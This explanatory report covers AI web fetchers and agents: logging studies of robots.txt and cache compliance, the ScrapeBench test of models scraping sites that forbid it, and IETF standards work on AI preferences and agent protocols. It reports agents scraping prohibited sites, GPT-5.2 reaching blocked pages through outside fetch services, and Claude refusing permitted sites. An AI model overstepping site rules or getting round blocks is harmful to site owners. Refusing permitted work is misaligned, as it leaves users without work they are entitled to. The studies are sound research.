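| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

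A score of 100% under the total ban means that the bot requested robots.txt and nothing else. ChatGPT-User scored 100% while OpenAI was still promising that it would obey the file. Kim and colleagues identified bots mainly by the names the bots gave, so an impostor could have lowered a company's score, and scrapers that posed as browsers didn't appear under their operators' names. Scrapers often use "headless" browsers, which run without a window, and these complied with the ban about 1% of the time.

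### What the fetchers did in autumn 2026

Chen and colleagues ran two websites and asked AI services questions about pages on them. Each page contained a code that nobody could guess, and each address carried a tag for the service being asked. The researchers used the server's log to see which requests a question had caused, and checked the answer for the code to see whether the service had read the page. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they tested the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to programmers. They also tested ten consumer apps and, less thoroughly, Google's tool.

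| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the User-Agent header | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser |
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Source addresses | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Networks | 1 | 2 | About 1,260 |
| Requests for robots.txt | None | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None the researchers could trace |
| Response to "unavailable, wait ten seconds" | Retried too soon | Gave up | Sent overlapping requests |

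Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. They inferred this from the absence of requests for the file, since the file on both test sites allowed every crawler to visit every page and so gave fetchers no rule to break. The inference is reasonable for OpenAI, because a fetcher that never reads the rules can hardly be following them, and OpenAI's documentation says they may not apply. OpenAI could in principle, however, reuse a copy of the file that another of its crawlers had collected. The inference is weaker for xAI, because the researchers couldn't have recognised a request for robots.txt from its fetcher. Such a request can't carry the researchers' tag, and the fetcher looks like a browser.

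The logs show that Anthropic's Claude-User reads robots.txt and rereads it after 60 to 70 minutes, much sooner than the 24 hours RFC 9309 allows. As with the other two fetchers, the logs don't show whether it stays away from disallowed pages. One more run with a Disallow line would have tested this for all three.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access, has figures from sites that did disallow them. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt in the first half of 2026. About 15% of the AI page-fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts all these visits as bypasses, regardless of what the vendor has promised. Still, the result for ChatGPT-User is what one would expect from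 OpenAI's documentation.

Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that fetches triggered by people's questions rose more than 15-fold on its network during 2025. These fetches' share of AI traffic is less certain. Fastly, another company that carries traffic for websites, put it at about a fifth of AI bot traffic in mid-2025, far above Cloudflare's 2%.

OpenAI's fetcher gives its name and OpenAI publishes its addresses, so a site's owner can easily tell when it ignores robots.txt. It has ignored the file anyway, so identification alone has not produced compliance. The owner can't tell when xAI has done the same. xAI's 8,286 requests came from almost as many addresses, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers, which one would expect to serve homes and mobile phones.

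### Overloaded servers

The researchers also had their servers return errors with a Retry-After header that specified a ten-second wait. They report that no service acted on it, but the services behaved very differently. Anthropic's fetcher sent one request and gave up, which put no more load on the server than waiting and retrying would have. OpenAI's gave up after a 429 (too many requests), but after a 503 (temporarily unavailable) it retried before the ten seconds had passed. xAI's sent five to seven overlapping requests after either error.

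xAI's fetcher was the heaviest burden in other tests too. It sent four to seven requests for a page that didn't exist, where the others sent one. When the server redirected it in an endless circle, it made 57 to 77 requests, while Anthropic's followed nine redirects and OpenAI's followed one. It also downloaded large pages in full, several times per question, but the model's answers drew only on the first half-megabyte.

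Anthropic's restraint has a drawback for its users. A page that failed once stayed missing from Claude's answers for up to about 11 hours after the researchers repaired it, because the service had stored the failure and didn't request the page again.

### One visit, many answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all keep pages that they fetch for one customer and use them to answer others. Chen and colleagues tested this by using one account to ask about a page, then using a second account to ask for a different code on the same page. In every completed trial, all three services supplied the second code without sending the server another request. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat also shared pages between logins every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI never did.

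Answering a second person from a page that only the first asked to see weakens the claim that a fetcher is simply one person's browser, but it also avoids the repeated visits that Koster objected to. Publishers may welcome the lighter load, but those who charge for each fetch are paid only once, however many answers the copy supports. The researchers also checked whether a page personalised through one customer's link could reach another customer, and found no such leak.

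Sites can forbid such reuse with the Cache-Control header, using "no-store" for all caches or "private" for shared ones only. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings and asked about each page again over 80 minutes. OpenAI's service reused every page for about half an hour regardless of the header, and xAI's reused every page for the whole test. Anthropic's also ignored the header until 15 October. From 17 October, it fetched "no-store" pages afresh in every run but still reused "private" ones.

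The effect on readers is much the same whether an AI service extracts text from a page or passes on the page itself, though a vendor could argue that these rules don't apply to extraction. On public pages that display a constantly rising number, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour out of date, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. One of those pages, run by the US standards institute NIST, is marked "no-store", yet in most rounds of questions Anthropic's service answered from a copy of it more than ten days old. The researchers couldn't explain why the service obeyed the header on their own sites but not on NIST's.

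### When the model has to decide

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether models respect a site's rules when a user asks them to scrape a page (collect its content automatically). They gave six models a simple tool that fetches any address and told each one to "Scrape the landing page of" a popular website. They counted a violation if the site prohibited scraping and the model fetched anything other than robots.txt or the legal terms.

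Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping. Most of these (1,024) stated the prohibition only in their terms of service, while 101 stated it only in robots.txt and 501 stated it in both.

The researchers worded the instruction in eight ways. The mildest did not mention rules. Others reminded the model that sites have policies, told it to comply, linked to the rules or pasted in their full text. The strongest combined the pasted text with a warning that breaking the rules could be illegal. A final version told the model to ignore the rules. The table shows how often the models left prohibited sites alone under four wordings, alongside results for people who did a similar task.

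| | No mention of rules | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
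| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Pasting in the text of the rules made the biggest difference. When given only the text, without a warning, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all complied more than 70% of the time. Links to the rules had much less effect, even though the models usually opened them. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt on every site that prohibited scraping and the terms on 82.8% of them, but still scraped most of the sites.

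Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 trials with violations and found that the model gave a reason in 535. In about 70% of those 535, the model had read robots.txt, found no obstacle there and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. In fewer than 1%, it rejected the terms as not legally binding.

The study's definition of a violation is broad, and some of these models acted more defensibly than their scores suggest. The definition includes breaking terms that only forbid copying, although every browser copies a page to display it. It also treats a robots.txt file that names any AI crawler as a ban on all six agents. Under RFC 9309, a rule for ClaudeBot doesn't apply to the researchers' tool, which identified itself as AcademicResearchBot. A model could therefore read the file correctly, open one page and still score a violation.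 In one trial, the link to Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling. Claude reported that it couldn't find the real terms and scraped the site, which also counted as a violation.

These objections matter most for the near-zero scores in the first column. They don't explain why Qwen still scraped 86% of the prohibited sites when given the full terms and a legal warning. All six models are also fairly old. Chen and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 that autumn, and nobody has published ScrapeBench results for either.

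### Refusing the right sites

A model that refused every request would get a perfect compliance score, so Imperial and colleagues also counted refusals on the 269 sites that don't prohibit scraping. The gap between the refusal rates on the two kinds of site measures how well the agent or person could tell them apart.

| | Refused, prohibited sites | Refused, other sites | Gap (percentage points) |
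|---|---|---|---|
| People, no mention of rules | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |
| Claude, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, full text | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini, full text | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |

In the last row, Claude refused 99.7% of the time, but it refused nearly as often on sites with no prohibition. It was therefore probably reacting to the phrase about ignoring the terms rather than to anything it knew about the site.

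Under the neutral instruction, people declined to scrape about half the time and five of the six agents almost never did, although Imperial and colleagues describe people's compliance as comparable to that of the agents. People weren't following the rules very closely, since they also declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites that had no rules. The 180 participants, all in the United States, saw 15 sites each and clicked either "Scrape this site" or "Do not scrape". Declining was as easy as agreeing, and no participant sent any traffic to a real site. Under the neutral instruction, they had no button for viewing the rules. The comparison shows that people are more hesitant than agents when they know little, but it is weaker evidence of what people would do at work when a manager wanted the data.

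### The fetcher's code and the model's judgement

Anthropic appears in both studies, with almost opposite results. For 99.9% of page requests, its own fetcher, Claude-User, had read robots.txt within the previous hour, while its model, given a neutral instruction and someone else's tool, scraped nearly every prohibited site. The studies used different Claude models, but the more important difference is that Anthropic built a robots.txt check into Claude-User and the ScrapeBench tool had none. A programmer who connects Claude to another fetcher does not get Anthropic's check, and Anthropic's promise to site owners covers only its own robots.

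The effect of wording also differed greatly between the two studies. Chen and colleagues varied the wording of their questions, and no fetcher's behaviour changed. In ScrapeBench, changing the wording moved Claude's compliance from almost nothing to 86%. Claude-User's change in October also suggests that a fetcher's compliance depends on its software rather than a model's judgement. Anthropic's service went from ignoring "no-store" to obeying it on the researchers' sites in every later run, presumably because someone had changed the software, since vendors can't adjust a model's judgement that precisely.

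But a fetcher can only follow rules that a simple program can read. Even if all six agents had used a fetcher that obeyed robots.txt perfectly, it would not have enforced the prohibitions of the 1,024 sites that stated them only in their terms. Adobe's robots.txt includes a plain-English sentence forbidding automated access without permission. A program following RFC 9309 would skip that sentence, but Claude read it and declined to scrape.

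Models depend on what the fetcher delivers. The car-rental company Budget displays its terms with JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. Claude's tool returned the page without the legal text, and Claude refused to scrape the site, even though it didn't prohibit scraping. Chen and colleagues found that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't run JavaScript, so they would also miss terms displayed this way.

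Imperial and colleagues suggest that vendors could supply the rules in the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. That would spare users from pasting in legal documents, but the model would have to process a long text for each new site and rely on whoever supplied it. When the researchers pasted in the rules with links to the originals, Claude opened the live robots.txt in only 1.6% of trials, so it would probably have accepted false terms pasted in by a user.

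A model can also bypass a check in the fetcher unintentionally. GPT-5.2 retrieved content from 409 of the ScrapeBench sites through outside services that fetch a page and return its text, in some cases after the site had blocked its first attempt. A fetcher that checks robots.txt only for the address it is about to open would read the outside service's file instead of the original site's.

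## Why has agreement on AI preferences been so hard to reach?

Robots.txt has no standard line for what a company may do with a page after its crawler or fetcher has copied it. In January 2025 the IETF set up its AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, to create one. Of current efforts, this group's work comes closest to testing whether the IETF can write a conduct norm for AI companies. The group planned to finish by September 2025, but participants were still arguing over definitions in November 2026.

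### What the group set out to write

The work grew out of a workshop the IAB held in Washington in 2024. The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes the methods publishers were already using. Some stated their wishes in terms of service, robots.txt or metadata embedded in their files, while others used paywalls or blocked particular crawlers. The report doesn't try to record a consensus.

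European law added some urgency. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) writes that drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models helped prompt the IETF's effort. Most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed the code, which commits them to follow sites' machine-readable preferences.

The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* covers work on a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. It excludes work on enforcing preferences, authenticating crawlers or auditing what companies train on. Even with a finished standard, therefore, a publisher could only state its preferences, and each company would decide how to respond.

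The group, which Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair, has two main drafts. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the vocabulary. Gary Illyes of Google and Thomson edit the attachment draft, which adds a new line to robots.txt. This example follows the format of one that Search Engine Land reproduces:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
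Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

The file lets crawlers visit everything outside /drafts/. It states a preference against AI training on what they collect, except for pages under /press/.

The syntax has caused little trouble compared with the categories, which the group has replaced more than once:

| Date | Categories in the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, which contained AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search |
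| September 2025 | The same, without AI use |
| October 2025 | Foundation model production, AI output, and search as a narrow kind of AI output |
| August 2026 | AI model training and search |

### A reader's own tools

The first serious dispute was about the "AI use" category, which the July 2025 draft defined as giving content to an already trained model. Publishers wanted this category because a model can draw on an article without having trained on it. In *grounding* (also called retrieval-augmented generation), when someone asks a question, an AI service finds relevant pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. Supporters of the category expected such uses to be central to new business models, according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025).

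But the definition also covered software that works for the reader. A blind person might have a model describe the photographs on a news site, and someone else might have a browser translate the articles. Both programs give the site's content to a trained model, so a publisher that refused AI use would be asking both readers to switch them off. Opponents of the category said it could conflict with accessibility laws and with exceptions to copyright, and would give publishers control over uses they had never controlled.

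After a meeting in London that July, Open Future called the two positions "irreconcilable". The editors kept the category and added a list of reasons someone might ignore a preference. People with disabilities could ignore one to get captions, libraries and archives could do so to make old web pages easier to find, universities could do so to support research, and sites that hosted users' uploads could do so to detect harmful material. The list didn't win over the opponents, who feared that a legislature might later make the preferences binding. On 8 August the chairs, who couldn't see "a path to consensus in the foreseeable future", told the editors to remove the AI use category.

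People who disagreed about much else also objected to the list of reasons for ignoring a preference. Eric Rescorla, a veteran IETF participant, argued that a standard that didn't require anyone to follow a preference didn't need to list excuses, and that readers would see any reason missing from the list as less valid. Chris Needham of the BBC wanted to leave the matter to policymakers. The list has since been removed, and the August 2026 draft does not cover what might justify ignoring a preference. Libraries and disabled readers have lost their named exceptions, but the category that most threatened them has also been removed.

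### The last call

The chairs issued a working group last call on the vocabulary in early September 2025, with two weeks for objections. Rescorla raised the most far-reaching objection, and Nottingham (2025) replied on the group's mailing list with eight issues drawn from it.

Rescorla objected mainly that the categories depended on how AI systems worked at the time. He asked the group to imagine a company that collects as many pages as its rivals but trains on only a few. To answer a question, its system looks up relevant pages in the company's own store and writes a response from them. A machine would still be using publishers' work to produce competing text, but a refusal of AI training would not apply to most of the pages because the model was never trained on them.

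Rescorla proposed sorting uses by their effect on the site, from indexing, which steers people towards a page, to substitution, which gives them something to use instead. Summaries fall in between, since they partly replace the page but may link to it. Rescorla admitted that these categories would be harder to define precisely, but saw little value in defining the wrong things precisely.

He also found the existing categories too broad. A crawler has to process a page automatically to find the links in it, so refusing "automated processing" amounted to refusing crawling, which site owners could already do with robots.txt. The draft's definition of AI could cover almost any statistical technique.

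Needham (2025) agreed that the draft wasn't ready, but was more worried that it lacked a category for grounding and so did not meet publishers' needs. Grounded answers could draw readers away from news organisations. They could also damage those organisations' reputations, because BBC research had found that AI assistants introduced errors and biases that weren't in the original articles. Needham also thought the search category was too broad, since a search engine could argue that an AI-written answer with links "directs users" to the sources. Publishers could not realistically refuse search, so they would have to accept whatever else the category allowed.

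After the last call failed, the group accepted much of Rescorla's reasoning in IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), which describes AI as "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, refusing AI is something like refusing the programming language Python, and it would be more useful for publishers to state which purposes they accept and let programmers choose the tools.

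### Where search begins and AI output ends

The group tried that approach at a meeting in Zürich that autumn. It started from a Microsoft proposal to judge systems by what they display, which Thomson's *aipref update* explains in detail. Search companies had told the group that they train models as a normal part of running a search engine, and that they couldn't promise to rank a site's pages properly if the site withheld them from that training. A preference about output avoids this problem because the company may still process the pages internally however it likes.

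The new vocabulary therefore had a category called AI output, for content that an AI system uses to generate what it shows people. Within that category, search covered only word-for-word excerpts with a link to the source. A publisher could allow search and refuse other AI output, which would keep its articles in search results but out of AI-written summaries.

It is harder to say when a system has used a page "in" its output, and Thomson identified the meaning of this phrase as an important open question. Suppose an assistant reads ten reviews and recommends a restaurant. The reviews determined the answer, but it doesn't quote any of them. People also disputed the label "search", since modern search engines do much more than show excerpts and links. Thomson saw no clear line between a search engine and a chatbot.

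By March 2026 the group had retreated, taking many of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary and aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product" (IETF, 2026). The minutes of its session that month record Nottingham saying that AI output had "seemed promising in Zurich" but had since drawn criticism. Nottingham also called the effect of preferences on assistive technology "a bit of a minefield", and noted that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them.

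The 19 August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories of use. AI model training means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Search means using content in an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct people to them, with a link to the original. Permission for search includes permission to train models if the company uses those models and their outputs only for search.

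Suppose a newspaper publishes the preference "train-ai=n, search=y". The definitions would apply to its articles as follows:

| What a company does with an article | Category | Newspaper's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a chatbot's model on it | AI model training | Disallowed |
| Trains a model that only ranks search results | Search | Allowed |
| Shows the headline and a short excerpt with a link | Search | Allowed |
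| Translates that headline or reads it aloud | Search | Allowed |
| Writes a summary above the search results | Neither | Unknown |
| Fetches it to answer a chatbot user's question | Neither | Unknown |

The draft settles the relationship between search and training fairly well, but the newspaper can't use it to state a preference about the last two uses, which are the ones Needham was worried about. Rescorla had asked during the last call what "unknown" meant in practice, since a company must either use an article or not. Keller and Thomson take no position on which it should do. A company that wants the article can reasonably treat "unknown" as permission, and a cautious one can treat it as refusal.

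The charter page gives August 2026 as the date for sending both drafts to the IESG, but the August vocabulary draft carries a warning that no part of it represents the group's consensus. Cooper gave a somewhat more hopeful account in early November. After a meeting at the end of August, the group was close to agreeing on AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of the search definition, but discussions about grounding and other uses of trained models were still contentious.

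### Why people fought over a voluntary preference

Keller and Thomson state that their draft does not ensure that anyone follows a preference. Agreement was still hard because the participants didn't believe the preferences would stay voluntary. Needham pointed out that the EU code refers to "any subsequent version" of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, so whatever the group attached to robots.txt might create legal obligations. He considered this a valid concern and asked the chairs to keep policymakers informed.

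Open Future thought that opponents of the AI use category had exaggerated the danger. The relevant part of the code covers only the training of general-purpose models, so it wouldn't give legal force to a preference about other uses. This is a good argument about the current code, but it couldn't reassure people about future laws. The European Commission was still working out how AI companies should recognise and respect opt-outs, and closed a consultation on the subject in January 2026, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). Each side therefore had reason to think that a definition in a voluntary standard might become the basis for a binding one.

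Without such a law, publishers would have to rely on trust even more than they do with robots.txt. Thomson observes that a site's owner can catch a crawler requesting a page that robots.txt disallows, but has no obvious way to see what a company does with a page after fetching it. In Becker's model, a company that ignored a publisher's preference about AI use would therefore have a close to zero chance of getting caught.

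The group's trouble resembles the deadlock over the meaning of "tracking" in Do Not Track, but some of the objections were technical and the group answered them, for instance by replacing a definition of AI that covered ordinary statistics. The dispute over grounding is mainly about who should control a use of published work and who should bear the resulting losses, and rough consensus is bad at settling such questions. Publishers lose readers when a machine answers in their place, but readers also lose something if publishers can forbid translations.

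Meanwhile, others published their own vocabularies. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that in September 2025 Cloudflare launched a set of robots.txt signals with separate categories for training, search and "ai-input". The RSL Collective, supported mainly by American online publishers and companies that deliver web traffic, released its own licensing protocol. Publishers could use these immediately, but AI companies were not obliged to read them.

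### The shared opt-out of 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, posted an Internet-Draft that takes a different approach to the syntax. The same day, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour it. Kelley told the group's mailing list that Anthropic had started building support too, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The draft gives this example:

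```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Kelley calls the name in the first line a "policy token". It stands for a use of the content, and no crawler uses it, although it looks like a crawler's name. A company that wants to train on a page looks for this group in the site's robots.txt and applies the usual longest-match rule. It would leave /news/today out of its training data but could train on /press-kit/logo.

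Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* has an advantage over the working group's own Content-Usage line because it adds no new kind of line or grammar to robots.txt. Existing parsers can already find a group of rules by its name, or token, and match paths against it, whereas Google's parser discards lines it doesn't recognise. A crawler whose operator doesn't know the token will treat the rules as instructions for another robot.

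The familiar words have a new meaning here, however. "Disallow" asks a company not to train on a page, but the crawler may still fetch it. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that the asterisk group doesn't apply either. A site that already tells every crawler to stay away has expressed no preference about training until its owner adds the new group. Eight days before the announcement, Google published a video explaining that robots.txt covers crawling and not how companies use content, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026).

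The four companies plan to start at different times, and the same lines will have different effects:

| Company | Start | What the opt-out will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, its service for developers |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only, with a separate setting for grounding |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training |
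| Anthropic | No date | Training |

Google's opt-out covers more because Google will treat the shared group as a refusal of Google-Extended, its existing token, unless the site has separate rules for that token. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, and Google documents no way to refuse only training. A newspaper that adds the group to keep its articles out of training data will therefore also remove them from the sources the Gemini app uses for its answers. The articles can still appear in Google's search results and AI Overviews.

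Microsoft could still use the same newspaper for grounding in Copilot, its assistant, unless the newspaper refused that separately. Microsoft has also let sites limit AI uses with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, but will stop following them on 1 March 2027. Once it detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. An owner who uses the new preferences to refuse training but forgets to refuse grounding could therefore open up pages that the old tags had protected.

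OpenAI hasn't explained which rule will win if a site's new group conflicts with its rule for GPTBot.

### Running code, or a private settlement?

Kelley posted the draft two weeks before IETF 127, the first IETF meeting after the announcement, opened in San Francisco on 14 November. The draft has no formal standing in the IETF. The working group could adopt it, merge it into the attachment draft or leave it alone, and Cooper expected a long debate. Cooper also thought the group's decision might not matter much. If the four largest search and AI companies read the token and site owners use it, the token becomes the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF publishes.

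The favourable view is that the IETF has often standardised existing practice. Its first HTTP document described what browsers and servers were already doing, and crawlers obeyed robots.txt for 28 years before it became an RFC. Kelley also relied on the open process for the hardest part, the definition of AI training that the token uses. The companies added a syntax that is easy to deploy and promised to follow it, which the charter did not allow the working group to require.

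The comparison with robots.txt has two weaknesses. None of the four companies was honouring the token when they made their announcements, so they had offered promises rather than running code. In 1994, robot authors worked out their text on an open mailing list, whereas the companies in 2026 must have coordinated before Kelley told the working group about the draft, since three of them endorsed it the same day. Cooper notes that OpenAI had contributed very little to the group until then.

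The companies' omissions are better evidence that they settled the terms to suit themselves. By October the group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, and Cooper argues that they could have given sites a simple way to allow search but refuse training. They supported a token for training alone, the use that publishers and AI companies had come closest to agreeing on. A shared way to refuse training hurts Google and Microsoft less than a shared way to refuse AI-written answers would, because sites could already refuse training by naming each company's crawler or token.

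The favourable view is mostly right about training. An open group wrote the definition, anyone can inspect the draft, and a publisher maintains one rule instead of dozens. But neither the group nor the four companies have produced a common rule for grounding, and each company decides for itself what a site can refuse.

A regulator helped publishers get a way to refuse AI-written answers in Google's search results. PPC Land reports that by June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had imposed a binding requirement on Google, which was launching a test version of the opt-out. Publishers still have no shared line that the four companies have promised to honour when they fetch pages to answer someone's question, which is what ChatGPT-User and Claude-User do.

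## What standards for agents are being written, and do they cover conduct?

AIPREF deals with pages that an AI service has already copied. Other groups are writing protocols for agents that do more than read, such as by calling a booking tool, handing a task to another agent or filling in a form on a website. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. Many other organisations, including ISO, IEEE and the OpenID Foundation, are working on parts of the problem.

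### Calling tools and handing over tasks

Companies wrote the two best-known protocols. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI models to tools. A restaurant that wants agents to book tables could run an MCP server. The agent's software requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool, the software sends the inputs, and the server returns the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, lets one agent give a task to another, even one built by a different company.

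RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) describes these two protocols as part of "a rush of competing, overlapping protocols". Both now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses open-source projects. Its Agentic AI Foundation hosts MCP and scheduled a conference on agents and MCP in San Jose for October 2026, according to Linux Foundation's *Schedule* (2026).

MCP contains some rules of conduct. Its 2025 editions let a server label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent, much as HTTP distinguishes GET from POST. But the labels are only hints, and clients are to distrust them unless they trust the server. The specification also recommends, with a SHOULD, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It states that the protocol can't enforce its principles on consent, so an agent could still book a table without asking its user.

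### Finding an agent

Before an agent can contact another, it needs an address. At the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, the backers of a proposed group called DAWN presented IETF's *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, whose main use case included an agent looking for another with specific capabilities. Eric Rescorla, whose objections had helped to reshape AIPREF's vocabulary, complained that the group would solve an easy problem and had "no plan to solve anything difficult", according to the session notes in IETF (2026).

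The IESG has since chartered DAWN, and IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows it as an active working group on 22 October. On 31 August, IESG member Roman Danyliw had blocked a draft charter covering discovery within a local network, within an organisation or between organisations. The IETF ballot record shows that he asked what this wording was supposed to limit. The approved charter gives an example for each setting, such as finding all the agents in a shop.

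Under that charter, a client will be able to ask for an agent's type, its address, the protocol it uses and the services it offers. The charter excludes searching the wider internet and choosing an agent by its capabilities, although the latter was central to the July proposal. It also excludes managing agents' identities and most ways of judging whether to trust them. The group must protect the information from tampering, so a client could tell that nobody had altered a hotel agent's entry, but not whether the agent would behave well. The milestones in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names (dawn)* (2026), set in the summer, schedule the protocol specification for December 2027.

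### Acting on web pages

An agent that uses a website usually has to read the page and imitate a person's clicks, which can fail when the layout changes. WebMCP, a browser interface that engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed in 2025, lets the page offer functions for the agent to call instead. A restaurant's page could offer a "book_table" function that takes a date and a number of diners, and a second function, labelled read-only, that checks for free tables. A W3C Community Group took up the proposal, but it is not yet a W3C standard. Google released an early preview in Chrome in February 2026.

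The W3C also has a Community Group on agent protocols. Its mailing list, W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025), includes threads about a W3C workshop on smart voice agents and about another proposed group on the meaning of agents' messages, which needed one more supporter. A Community Group needs only five supporters to start, so starting one shows interest in a subject rather than agreement about it.

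### The agentproto session

The IETF's broadest proposal is Agent Communication Protocols, or agentproto. Its backers have changed the plan several times. In January 2026, Raggett (2026) of the W3C shared a version that would have used A2A as the starting point for a new protocol between agents. *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (Internet Society, 2026) describes a session the IETF held in March to coordinate this work with efforts at the W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, the mobile phone standards body. At that session, *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026) proposed work on sessions, service calls, human involvement and access tokens with limited powers. By July, the main idea was a layer that both MCP and A2A could run on.

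The slides for the July session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), use a business trip as an example. A user asks an assistant to arrange the trip, and the assistant gives the flight and the hotel to separate agents, which call on others. The user then asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach every agent working on the hotel and interrupt any large transfer in progress, without affecting the flight. The backers call the information that links these tasks *context*. They argued that HTTP can't manage context because it treats each request separately. The two main standards they proposed were a session protocol for starting, maintaining and ending long exchanges of voice, text and data, and a framework describing how that protocol fits with existing ones.

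The session on 23 July was a BoF meant to lead to a working group, and the IETF attendance list has 368 names. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, and IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
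| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a group "with this charter", but about three-quarters rejected the charter's scope. Most likely, many people wanted the group to exist and expected to fix the charter first. The chairs invited changes. The result was not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists.

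The 124 people who voted against the scope disagreed on what should replace it. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of features that would make the new parts work. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework, while Ted Hardie wanted to write it first. Pamela Dingle wanted revocation considered for the charter, since a session is easy to start and hard to revoke. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the backers, warned against treating "is it correct" as though it meant "is it complete". The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many people wanted rules on behaviour.

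Forty-two people were willing to implement the protocols, fewer than a third of the number willing to write or review documents. That is a poor ratio for a body that values running code, though promotion to Internet Standard requires only two implementations. It matters more whether the developers of MCP and A2A would build on the new layer, which a show of hands at an IETF meeting can't establish.

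IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed agentproto as "Not chartered yet" before the July session, and it is unclear whether it has since become a working group. DAWN's October charter mentions agentproto among the groups to coordinate with, which suggests that people expected it to continue but doesn't show that it was approved.

### Leaving behaviour out

The draft charter put "agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics" out of scope. It also excluded "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating (presenting false information as fact). Asking the user to confirm an action to limit the damage from a hallucination stayed in scope. The group could therefore define the message an agent sends to ask whether to pay a deposit, but not when the agent must send it.

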